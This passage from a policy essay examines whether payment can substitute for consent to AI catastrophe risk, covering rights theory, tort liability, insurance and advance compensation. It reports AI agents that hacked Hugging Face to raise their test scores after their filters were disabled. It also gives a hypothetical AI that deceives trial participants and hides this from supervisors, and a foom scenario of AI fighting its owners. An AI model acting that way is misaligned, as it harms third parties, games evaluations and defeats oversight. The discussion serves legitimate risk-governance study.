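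Richard Posner's work suggests a way to reconcile the two ideas, which is to treat a victim who accepts full compensation as having consented after the fact. Coleman and Kraus call this argument deeply confused. It implies that a woman hit by a reckless driver could withhold her consent only by refusing the money he owed her, and that if she demanded the money because he had wronged her, she would be consenting to the wrong.

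The same driver is a problem for the view that rights guarantee only welfare. Economists want to condemn reckless driving because its expected harm exceeds the cost of taking care. But if the driver has paid in full, the woman has received all the welfare her right guaranteed, so on this view economists cannot say that he violated it. Coleman and Kraus conclude that even someone who cares only about efficiency should sometimes give people rights to control what happens to them.

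They propose that calling something a right only marks it for special protection, while property and liability rules specify what the protection is. The law can combine the two kinds of rule in different ways. It might treat either agreement or payment as sufficient, so that someone who takes without asking and then pays has fully respected the right. Or it might treat only agreement as sufficient and order payment as a remedy for wrongdoing, in which case the holder still has a complaint after she is paid.

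A court might order the same sum in both situations, so we can't tell from the amount of damages whether the defendant was entitled to do what he did. Punitive damages are better evidence. The $100,000 award in the Wisconsin trailer case makes sense only if paying for the trivial damage would not have made the crossing legitimate.

A law providing compensation for AI disasters would be ambiguous in the same way unless it specified whether a company that paid had been free to take the risk. Coleman and Kraus think the answer depends on the purpose of the right and on facts about the world, and that nobody can derive it from the word "right". This seems correct, but it means that a legislator cannot work out from their theory which version of the law to choose.

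### Does exposure take anything from a person?

The examples so far have mostly involved someone who loses something, but McCarthy argues that people also have a right not to be put at risk. He doesn't think this right would make ordinary life impossible, because others may infringe it when the good they do sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person exposed.

McCarthy measures the burden by expected harm, so a 10% chance of a harm of 10 units counts the same as a 1% chance of a harm of 100 units. On this measure, very little good is needed to justify driving past someone's house, and much more is needed to justify speeding. In normal circumstances, no amount would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

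One might reply that a risk that never causes harm takes nothing from the person exposed to it. Thomson's objections, which McCarthy reports, lend this some support. If I drive past you with a one in ten million chance of killing you and you never notice, it sounds strange to say that I have infringed your rights, and stranger still to say that I should compensate you. If every infringement requires compensation, McCarthy's view seems to imply that drivers owe money to everyone they pass.

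McCarthy answers that a driver can compensate people for a risk without sending each of them a payment. Suppose I impose a one in ten chance that you will lose $100, and you don't care about risk for its own sake. I could give you $10 now. Or I could guarantee to pay you $100 if you lose it, which would leave you no worse off whatever happens. He calls these the Direct Payment Rule and the Natural Lottery Rule. For a one in ten thousand risk, direct payments would be due about ten thousand times as often as payouts under the guarantee. They would also require somebody to know the probability, which the guarantee does not. He therefore thinks the guarantee should govern most risks, which explains why drivers usually pay only the people they injure.

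This answers the point about unpaid debts, but only for harms that money can repair. The guarantee is worth nothing to a person who dies. For risks of death, McCarthy would have to rely on direct payment instead, which requires knowing probabilities that he admits are notoriously difficult to determine.

He offers other evidence for a right against risk. People may sometimes use force to stop someone from endangering them, which is easy to explain if the danger itself infringes a right. A critic could answer that we may stop a threatened harm because the harm itself would violate a right. A case in which the danger has passed is harder for the critic to explain. If a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the chamber is empty, he has harmed nobody and nothing is left to prevent, yet most people would say he wronged her.

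The objection that such a right would cover trivial risks also loses some force when many people face those risks together. In one of McCarthy's examples, Smith can dump a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one in 100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one in a million chance. Using the river would cause one expected death, 100,000 times as many as using the pond. Yet if only high risks infringed rights, and one in a million was too low to count, Smith would infringe the neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's by using the river. McCarthy takes this as a reason to let small infringements add up, although he grants that philosophers have no settled theory of how.

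On McCarthy's account, the good a risk does must justify imposing it, and payment can't make it permissible. The duty to compensate comes from infringing the right. McCarthy also thinks that someone whose project passes this test should normally seek consent first, even though she need not obtain it. The duty to ask lapses if asking would be too onerous, as it often is with large numbers of people. Even if the duty applied to an AI company, it would be odd, because the company might have to ask for consent but could go ahead if people refused.

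### Fifty cents or $500,000

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who bear a risk and get none of the benefit. He uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so they would not kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort.

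Endörfer borrows the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people are in his position, and each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling debris. Jeb loses his left arm. *Ex ante* contractualists assess his complaint as it stood before the accident, when his risk was remote, and conclude that air travel is permissible. *Ex post* contractualists consider the harm that somebody can be expected to suffer. About ten people will have injuries like Jeb's, and each has a stronger complaint than a passenger who must give up flying, so on this view air travel would have to stop if there were no compensation.

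Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. If the airlines guarantee it, the injured no longer have the strongest complaint, so even an *ex post* contractualist can permit the flights. But a one-in-a-million chance of receiving $500,000 has an expected value of 50 cents, so the airlines could instead pay 50 cents to each of the ten million people at the same expected cost of $5 million. Someone who cares only about expected value would have no reason to prefer the guarantee to the 50 cents, and would prefer a dollar in advance to either. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that he has already been paid. He concludes that *ex ante* contractualism cannot explain why victims should receive compensation for the harm they actually suffer.

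A defender might say that we would still have a duty to help Jeb. Endörfer replies that if this duty is worth about $500,000 to Jeb, *ex post* contractualists can rely on it too, and their view no longer looks too strict. But if the duty covers only a trip to the emergency room, the defender's view is still callous.

Endörfer's answer to people who dislike risk is less convincing. They might reject the 50 cents and insist on the guarantee, as people do when they buy insurance. He says that a larger payment in advance would change their minds and gives $10,000 as an example. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or 20,000 times the expected cost of the guarantee. He points out that contractualists count only the burden on each contributor. But even if 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would owe $1,000 instead of five cents, and any of them could object to that.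 A smaller payment might be enough, though.

Endörfer does not think compensation excuses everything. For example, a person may not point a six-chambered gun with five bullets at a stranger's legs and pull the trigger, even if they pay for any wound, because people can reject some kinds of treatment whatever the consequences. Compensation may also cost so much that those who must pay it have good reason to prefer a ban.

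The requirements are strictest for deaths. If a practice will foreseeably kill someone, it must stop unless a ban would lead to more deaths or to more harms of similar weight. Ambulances may break traffic rules if doing so kills one person but saves two, while planes that merely take people on holiday perhaps should not fly over houses. Endörfer accepts that the theory is demanding, but thinks this is justified because it forbids foreseeable deaths for minor benefits.

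### Paying instead of asking

These accounts let payment substitute for consent under different conditions. The table also gives the likely answer to someone like Sobel's Hughes.

| | When may someone pay instead of asking? | Can one sincere refuser stop the project? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick, as Sobel reads him | The payment leaves each person no worse off by her own judgement, asking would cost too much, and the practice does not spread general fear. | Yes, if no payment would satisfy him. |
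| Coleman and Kraus | The purpose of the right is one that payment alone can serve. | Only if the right requires his agreement. |
| McCarthy | The good sufficiently outweighs the burden, and asking would be too onerous or the person has refused. Compensation is then due. | No, unless his burden is too great to justify. |
| Endörfer | Compensation reduces the victim's complaint below that of people who would lose the benefit, and the conduct is not objectionable in itself. | No, because contractualists consider the reasons people typically have. |

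A danger that might kill everyone at once is a problem for Endörfer's rule about foreseeable harm. He counts a harm as foreseeable if each of *n* people faces a chance of roughly 1/*n*, and treats this as meaning that someone will almost certainly suffer it. The two tests differ even when the risks are independent, because a 1/*n* risk to each person then leaves only a 63% chance that anyone is harmed. The risk to Jeb's neighbours passes both tests, since ten million independent chances of one in a million make at least one injury 99.995% likely.

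Now suppose that a project has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people. Each person's risk is 80 million times greater than one in eight billion, but there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. If foreseeable means almost certain, an *ex post* contractualist may discount the deaths by their probability, and could be stricter about airlines than about risking everyone's life. Endörfer wrote about routine activities and does not discuss a risk like this. But his definition suggests one way to avoid this result, because it concerns what we can expect from permitting a type of conduct. If developers took 300 independent risks of this size, the chance of disaster would be about 95%, so a contractualist who judged the practice as a whole would have to treat the deaths as foreseeable.

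## Could damages after an AI catastrophe protect the people at risk?

Damages can protect people against AI accidents that the developer can pay for. They do much less against a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth, and after extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive them. Under rule two, people at risk can't refuse the risk, so they depend on compensation and on how careful the prospect of paying it makes the developer.

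### Losses a developer can pay

American tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than broken contracts, already applies to AI accidents. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine that a company's researchers test a model by having it write a computer worm. The worm escapes and damages millions of machines around the world. The owners could sue for negligence, and would win if they proved that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their losses.

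That may be difficult to prove. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that a negligence suit examines how someone did something, and rarely whether they should have done it at all. After a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether his trip was worth the danger. Someone injured by an AI system would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may be none if nobody knows how to make such a system safe.

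Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. They could extend it to training and releasing unpredictable AI systems, but he doesn't expect them to without some persuasion. Even strict liability would leave out part of the loss when someone dies, because tort awards, Weil says, don't count what the person's life was worth to her. He would like to see this corrected.

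Something close to the imagined accident happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and had switched off the filters meant to block dangerous activity. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would improve their test scores. This account comes from a legal complaint summarized in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

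Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, but Hugging Face did not go to court. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Delangue later told CNN the talks were going well. He also said that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest AI developers.

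Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. There appears to be no public record of any payment to Hugging Face or the others.

Other parties have sued. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a New York non-profit, filed the complaint about the Hugging Face attack in September. It accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), but it seeks an injunction and no damages. California's attorney general brought his own case in November. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), the hacked company pays for the cleanup after such a break-in.

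The Hugging Face case should have been fairly easy for a liability rule. The attacker was known, had admitted what happened, and could afford to pay. Delangue may have had good reasons to prefer a deal, and the possibility of a lawsuit may have helped him negotiate. But damages deter a company only to the extent that it expects its victims to claim them. For accidents of this size, a liability rule can protect people if they are willing and able to sue.

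### When the harm exceeds what the company is worth

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a project with a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion in harm, roughly what the world produces in a year. The expected harm is $1 trillion. The company can't pay more than it has, and would pay only if the disaster happened, so it expects to pay at most 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the project would earn $50 billion, the company has a financial reason to go ahead, even though the expected harm to other people is 20 times what the project would earn.

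The next table compares this disaster with two others, assuming the same company and a 1% chance of each.

| | Harm if it happens | Expected harm | Most the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss the company can pay | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Survivable disaster beyond its means | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Extinction | Eight billion deaths | 80 million deaths | Nothing |

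Being judgment-proof also distorts a company's choice of precautions. Suppose that $20 billion of safety work would halve the chance of the $100 trillion disaster. It would save other people $500 billion on average, but the company would save only $5 billion and would have no financial reason to do the work. A precaution that limited the damage to $2 trillion would be worth $980 billion to other people and nothing to the company, which would be bankrupt either way. Weil's Noema article *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about a system that might kill a million people. Once the damages would exceed what the company and its insurers could pay, the company has no financial reason to limit any additional harm.

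The disaster's victims would get at most one cent for each dollar they lost, and probably less, because a company that had just caused such a disaster would no longer be worth $1 trillion. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider it unfair or bad for society. Ordinary damages therefore give people very little protection against a disaster of this size, even if the courts survive it.

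### Charging for near misses

Weil's remedy is to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident that could have gone much worse. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants fall ill and sue. Their harm comes to $100,000 each, or $10 million in total.

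The trial also showed that the system would deceive people to achieve its goals. Suppose the jury finds that releasing it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm was $2 billion, so the jury awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation. A company that expected such awards would have to take the risk of catastrophe into account before releasing the system, even though nobody could collect damages for the catastrophe itself.

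This works only if a smaller accident is likely to come first. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, H its cost, and q the chance that the system first causes an accident over which somebody sues. To make the company expect to pay for the whole risk, the punitive damages have to be

pH / q.

In the clinical trial example, $2 billion is the right amount if a lawsuit was certain. If the chance of a lawsuit was only one in ten, the award would have to be ten times as large, because the company would pay nothing nine times out of ten.

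| Chance of a lawsuit over a smaller accident | Damages needed for a 0.2% risk of $1 trillion | Damages needed for a 1% risk of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $2 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 10 | $20 billion | $10 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 trillion | $1 quadrillion |

A company worth $1 trillion could pay the first two amounts in the middle column. In the right-hand column, the damages would take everything it owned even if a lawsuit were certain, and if a lawsuit were any less likely, the company couldn't pay them in full. Weil accepts a version of this limit. He told AXRP that his scheme needs a high probability of a near miss before the catastrophe, and that if a system had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the award would be too big to pay. So near-miss damages can help with small risks of very large harms, but they can do little about a project as dangerous as the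 one with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm.

The scheme might also reward companies for suppressing warning signs. The company in the example could retrain its system to be honest, which might be difficult and expensive, or it could add a cheap filter that blocks misleading messages to patients. The filter would prevent the lawsuit but leave the system as deceptive as before. Weil acknowledges this problem and would adjust the punitive damages according to how much the precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the large risk.

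A critic might doubt that this fully solves the problem, because the jury has to adjust damages either down or up. If it decides that a filter was the obvious precaution, it awards little, and the company pays almost nothing for releasing a dangerous system. If it awards a lot, the next company has a strong reason to install the filter.

Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of a negligence suit may also discourage companies from investigating or recording the risks of their models, since the records could later help a plaintiff. Similarly, after cyberattacks, insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, according to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*.

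Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest strict liability as one remedy, because a company gains less from hiding evidence of carelessness if it has to pay whether or not it was careless. But under Weil's scheme the company would still gain from hiding evidence of how bad the accident might have been, because the punitive damages depend on that severity. Their other suggestion, a legal duty to investigate and document risks, seems more useful here.

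American courts would also have to change their rules. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has limited how far such awards may exceed compensation, but in the clinical trial example the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil told AXRP that courts were unlikely to make this change on their own, because they had not followed a similar proposal from the better-known scholars Polinsky and Shavell. He is more hopeful about legislation, and was still presenting the framework in February 2026, in the Harvard Law School talk *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

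### A formula for rapid takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed a simpler version for one kind of catastrophe, known as "foom". In a foom, an AI system finds a way to improve itself very quickly, its values change as it does so, and it becomes too powerful to stop before its owners notice. Hanson writes in *Foom Liability* that he is less worried about this than many people are, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was real and impose little burden if it wasn't.

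He reasons that a disaster with so many specific ingredients should have many near misses, in which only some of them are present. His formula for damages is

D = (M + H) × Fᴺ.

H is the harm to the victims, and M is a fixed amount above zero, so that even a harmless incident costs the company something. N is the number of the following eight conditions that contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had negligent supervisors, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property. Each one that contributed multiplies the damages by F, which is greater than one.

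Suppose that M is $1 million and F is 2. The clinical trial did $10 million of harm, and at least two conditions contributed, since the system acted as an agent and deceived people. Counting only those two, the company would owe $44 million, about a fiftieth of what it would owe under Weil's calculation. The two amounts would match if F were about 13.5. If all eight conditions had been present, the company would owe $2.8 billion with F still at 2.

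The formula's main attraction is that it spares the jury from estimating the chance of catastrophe. Weil objected in the AXRP interview that it is rather arbitrary, because it gives all the conditions equal weight and a jury would struggle with a system that was only partly improving itself. He would prefer a rough estimate of the actual risk. Hanson's approach seems better suited to a court that doubts it can make one, but the legislature would still need some idea of the danger to choose F. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about foom, said he could see the rule helping if it applied worldwide.

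### Courts or regulators?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should play only a supporting role to regulation, but they grant that it has advantages. Courts can judge harm after it has happened, and companies may find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency. Liability can also encourage a company to take more care than regulations require.

But if they had to choose one, they would choose regulation. Someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Lawsuits can take years, and most end in settlements that create no new law. Liability also favours the most optimistic developer, while regulation could require every company to take certain precautions, however optimistic it was.

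Weil replies that regulators don't know which precautions to require. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, and the companies understand their systems better than any agency does. He wants to give the companies a financial reason to work out how to make them safe. A jury would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, but so would a regulator deciding how strict to be, and the jury would have seen how the system failed. If tort law develops too slowly, a legislature can set the liability rules in advance.

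Weil's case is strong for dangers that reveal themselves gradually. But the extra knowledge he relies on arrives only after an accident, and only if the accident is survivable. He concedes that liability works badly if companies can be confident that no near miss will occur. He also says that no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain capability level could ensure safety. This counts against the ordinary safety standards that van der Merwe and colleagues favour, but it does not make liability any better at preventing disasters that come without warning.

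### Finding someone who can pay

The law could require AI companies to buy insurance, as it requires drivers to. Weil would require more coverage for systems with more dangerous abilities. A company would then have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough, which would be useful if the company's managers were too optimistic.

Weil believes insurance policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. His interviewer on AXRP noted that American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so such a policy would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. It would cover one ten-thousandth of a $100 trillion loss. An insurer whose liability stops at $10 billion has no more reason than a bankrupt company to care about losses above that amount. If the law instead required $100 trillion of cover, nobody could sell it and the project would stop. A LessWrong author, responding to Hanson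 in a post also called *Foom Liability*, at first thought Hanson's proposal would amount to a near-total ban, but came to favour requiring the most ambitious companies to carry $10 billion to $100 billion of cover.

Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy as much cover as they need. He wants AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, so that each company has a reason to watch the others. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that if the damages from a disaster would bankrupt the company responsible, the rest of the industry could pay the remainder. With five companies worth $1 trillion each, this would raise the expected payment in the example from $10 billion to $50 billion, still only 5% of the expected harm.

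AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, under which investors deposit money in a separate legal entity and the AI company pays them a high return each year. If a specified kind of disaster happens, the deposit pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors eventually get it back. The return would depend partly on an independent rating of the company's safety practices, so safer companies would pay less.

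The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a total return of 10% to 14%. If five companies each paid about $10 million a year, they could raise $350 million to $500 million, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion later. The money would be there when people needed it, because a company that went bankrupt could not spend it first, but $500 million is only 0.0005% of $100 trillion.

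AI Frontiers expects the higher safety standards that come with the bonds to make extinction less likely too. This could work if the same precautions prevent both small and large disasters. But investors lose their whole deposit in any disaster large enough to use up the bond. The price they demand therefore depends on how likely such a disaster is, and they have no financial reason to care how many more people die once the bond is used up.

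### The cap on nuclear damages

Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power plants in the 1950s because one accident could have ruined them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plant operators to buy private insurance, promised government money for losses beyond that coverage, and capped total liability at $560 million per accident. Congress later replaced most of the government money with a fund that every reactor owner must pay into after a serious accident, and raised the cap to roughly $16 billion.

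People living near two planned plants in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, and a federal court ruled it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It held that Congress could limit liability to encourage nuclear power, and that nobody has a vested right to the ordinary rules on damages. The justices thought a guaranteed fund was a fair substitute for suing a company that might soon run out of money. They also relied on Congress's promise to do whatever was necessary to protect the public if losses exceeded the cap.

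The Act therefore gave the neighbours rule two for losses up to $560 million. Above that, they were much closer to rule three, because the operator could impose the loss without paying and the neighbours could only hope that Congress kept its promise. They had not consented to any of this. *Duke Power* shows that an American legislature can probably limit damages for a survivable AI disaster in the same way, but not that the people at risk would be treated fairly.

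Trout reports that nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Weil still opposes copying the Price-Anderson Act for AI. He argues that regulation can deal with nuclear risks above the Act's liability cap because engineers know how to make a plant safe. Since nobody knows how to do this for very capable AI systems, he wants their developers to bear the risks above such a cap themselves.

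### AI liability laws in late 2026

The AI laws passed so far do little to change who pays for a catastrophe. California's AB 316, signed in 2025, prevents a company from escaping liability by arguing that its AI acted on its own. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it, and the law does not help a victim collect from a company that has run out of money.

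California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires large developers to report on their safeguards and protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the Act gives people injured in an accident no new claim for damages. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers more clearly liable for certain catastrophic harms, according to Trout.

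In 2025, members of Congress introduced bills to expand or limit liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published certain information about their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned a year earlier that such conditional protection could leave companies with little reason to do more than the conditions require.

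The EU's revised product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that the company was negligent. The directive should make it easier to win compensation for ordinary accidents, but it doesn't require developers to hold enough money or insurance to pay for a catastrophe.

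### When nobody is left to sue

Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. As in Häggström's calculation, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths, or $80 billion at $10 million per life. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss from destroying the world is $1 million. The prospect of damages would not increase that loss, because there would be no court left to order them.

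The company's managers would die too, which may frighten some of them more than bankruptcy. But this gives them a reason to be careful under any legal rule, including one that lets them take the risk without paying for it.

Near-miss damages are the only part of the liability rule that could still help, because a court can award them while everyone is alive. They might work if dangerous AI systems tend to fail in small ways first. Weil thinks such systems often would, for example because one tries to seize control before it can succeed. His interviewer on AXRP was more worried about a system that seems fine until it does something terrible and gets away with it. Nobody knows which is more likely, and Weil agrees that other policies would be necessary if dangerous systems gave no warning.

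Even if near-miss damages made companies more careful, they would not compensate most of the people exposed to the risk of extinction. In the clinical trial example, the 100 participants would share $2 billion, while the many other people the system had endangered would receive nothing.

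## Could people be paid in advance for bearing the risk?

If nobody can collect damages after extinction, any compensation has to be paid beforehand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, proposed this in 2023 under the name "apocalypse insurance". An ordinary insurer would be willing to cover a developer against causing extinction, because it would never have to pay a claim. Soares would instead have the developer immediately pay every person it endangers, in return for being allowed to take the risk. The name is a little misleading, since the developer would be buying permission rather than insurance.

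Soares defends advance payment on libertarian grounds. He thinks that someone who takes huge risks with other people's lives, keeps the gains and leaves them the losses is committing a kind of theft. He expects some readers to object that they would never accept payment for such a risk, and answers that they already let planes fly over their houses. If the risk is small enough and the payment large enough, both sides should gain. He doesn't present this as a finished scheme, and he doubts that the world could run one. In the meantime, he wants governments to halt advanced AI development.

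He also leaves open which kind of rule he has in mind. Sometimes he describes a trade in which the exposed person takes the money because she prefers it to safety. That is a property rule, because anyone who dislikes the price can refuse. At other times he imagines society estimating the danger, perhaps with prediction markets, and charging the developer for it. That is a liability rule with payment in advance. It overrides a refusal just as damages would, but it pays the person before any catastrophe, when she can still use the money.

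### A bill for eight billion people

The value of a statistical life is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, and American regulators put it at about $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, multiplies this by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per head in a year. Paying that amount to all eight billion people in the world would cost $800 trillion, about eight years of world output.

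An authority could assign lower values to lives in poorer countries. By Jones's figures, an American life is worth about 118 times annual output per head. If the same ratio applied everywhere, someone in a country that produces $1,000 per head would get $1,180 for the 1% risk. The total would fall to about $118 trillion, still more than the world produces in a year.

Richard Posner used a much lower value in a 2004 book on catastrophes. He put each life at only $50,000 when considering the remote chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet, because he adjusted the value of a life to the size of the risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on the same danger, objects that a life doesn't lose value when the chance of ending it is small. It returns to $5 million per life, or $30 quadrillion for the six billion people then alive. The objection is fair about the value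 of a life, but perhaps too quick to conclude what people would charge for bearing the risk. As the man with the leg showed, the price someone asks for accepting a small chance of a loss need not be a fixed fraction of what he would ask for the certain loss.

The last column of the table shows the greatest risk a large developer could pay for if it had revenue of $70 billion a year and handed over all of it.

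| Value of a life | Owed per person for a 1% risk | Owed in total for a 1% risk | Risk that $70 billion would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone | $100,000 | $800 trillion | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 118 times national output per head | $14,700 on average | $118 trillion | 1 in 168,000 |
| $50,000 for everyone | $500 | $4 trillion | 1 in 5,700 |

In the first row, each person on Earth would receive $8.75. A developer whose project carried a 1% risk would owe more than 11,000 times that.

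Even $100,000 is probably too little. Jones's figure is what Americans would pay to avoid the risk, and like the airline passengers who already have a seat, they would probably ask for more to accept it.

Jones asks how much society should spend on making AI less dangerous, rather than how much to pay people for bearing the risk. He suggests that spending 5% of output a year could be justified if a 1% risk will arrive at some point in the next two decades. In about two-thirds of his simulations, it is worth spending at least 1% of output a year, even if future generations count for nothing. In most of the others, it is best to spend nothing, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. His question suggests an objection to apocalypse insurance. Having to pay may make a developer more careful, but once the developer has paid, the payments don't make the system any safer, and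 many people might prefer to have the $100,000 spent on reducing the risk.

### When no payment is enough

Multiplying $10 million by the risk works only when the risk is small. It implies that a person would accept a 50% chance of death for $5 million and certain death for $10 million. The philosopher John Broome explains in the lecture *How to value a person's life* that money is worth less to a person as her chance of death rises, because she is less likely to be alive to spend it. If it is worth nothing to her once she is dead, no amount can compensate her for a very high risk.

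We can work out where the price disappears. Let w be what a person has now, x the payment, p the chance that she dies, and u the utility she gets from what she has. Set the utility of death at 0. She accepts the payment only if

(1 − p) × u(w + x) ≥ u(w).

Now assume that more money always makes her better off but that her utility never reaches some ceiling U. However large x is, the left side stays below (1 − p) × U. So if (1 − p) × U is no more than u(w), every finite payment is too small. Rearranging this, a sufficient payment exists only if

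p < 1 − u(w)/U.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supplies numbers for an example. He measures consumption in multiples of the American average, which he takes as $40,000 a year. In one version of his model, a person who consumes c has utility 7 − 1/c. The average American therefore has a utility of 6, and however rich she becomes, it stays below 7. Her limit is 1 − 6/7, or about 14.3%. The table gives what she would need in return for various risks if the danger were immediate and she would otherwise live 40 more years.

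| Risk of death | Extra consumption per year | Total over 40 years | $10 million times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,600 | $103,000 | $100,000 |
| 5% | $18,500 | $738,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% | $80,000 | $3.2 million | $1 million |
| 14% | $1.68 million | $67 million | $1.4 million |
| 15% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | $1.5 million |

At 1%, the two methods give nearly the same amount. At 10%, the simple multiplication gives less than a third of what she needs, and at 15% it still gives a price, although she would not sell.

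Advance payment helps her a little if the danger is some years away. If she received unlimited money ten years before the danger arrived, she could live a quarter of her remaining life in luxury whatever happened later, and her limit would rise to 19%.

The limit depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number often written γ. The example sets γ at 2. Her limit falls to 7.7% if γ is 3 and rises to 25% if it is 1.5, a value that Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats as realistic. If γ is 1, utility has no ceiling, so a large enough payment could compensate her for any risk short of certain death. Jones finds that society would then accept any chance of extinction below 100% in return for infinite consumption, a result he reasonably calls unappealing.

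His fuller model gives lower limits because people can expect to get richer even without advanced AI. An immediate jump to infinite consumption then justifies a risk of at most 7.1% when γ is 2, and 2.6% when it is 3. These limits are for a planner who weighs everyone's welfare together, so they don't show whether each person would agree to the risk.

### Who estimates the risk?

Published estimates of the danger fall on both sides of these limits. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. A survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which Jones cites, found a median of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and averages above 10%. Häggström puts the current risk in double digits, and Soares thinks disaster is close to certain.

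At 0.38%, the simple calculation gives $38,000 per person, or about $300 trillion in total. At 10%, it gives $1 million per person, or $8 quadrillion. No developer could pay either total, so the disagreement might not matter in practice for a project this dangerous. It matters more in principle. If the superforecasters are right, the American in the example would accept the risk for some amount of money, and the only question is whether anyone could afford it. But no amount would be enough for her if Häggström is right and the risk is, say, 20%.

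It would also matter for any single model, since these estimates cover many years and many systems. A developer could claim that its next release adds less than one chance in a million, and somebody would have to check. Prediction markets, which Soares suggests, would work poorly here because a trader who correctly bets on extinction never collects, and so has little reason to bid the price up to the probability they believe. Experts could set the number, but they have no past extinctions to learn from, and the choice of experts would largely determine the answer.

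Advance payment therefore gives up the main advantage of paying damages after the event, which is that nobody has to agree on the probability of harm beforehand. If each person may use her own estimate, the payment must be high enough to satisfy the most worried person in the world.

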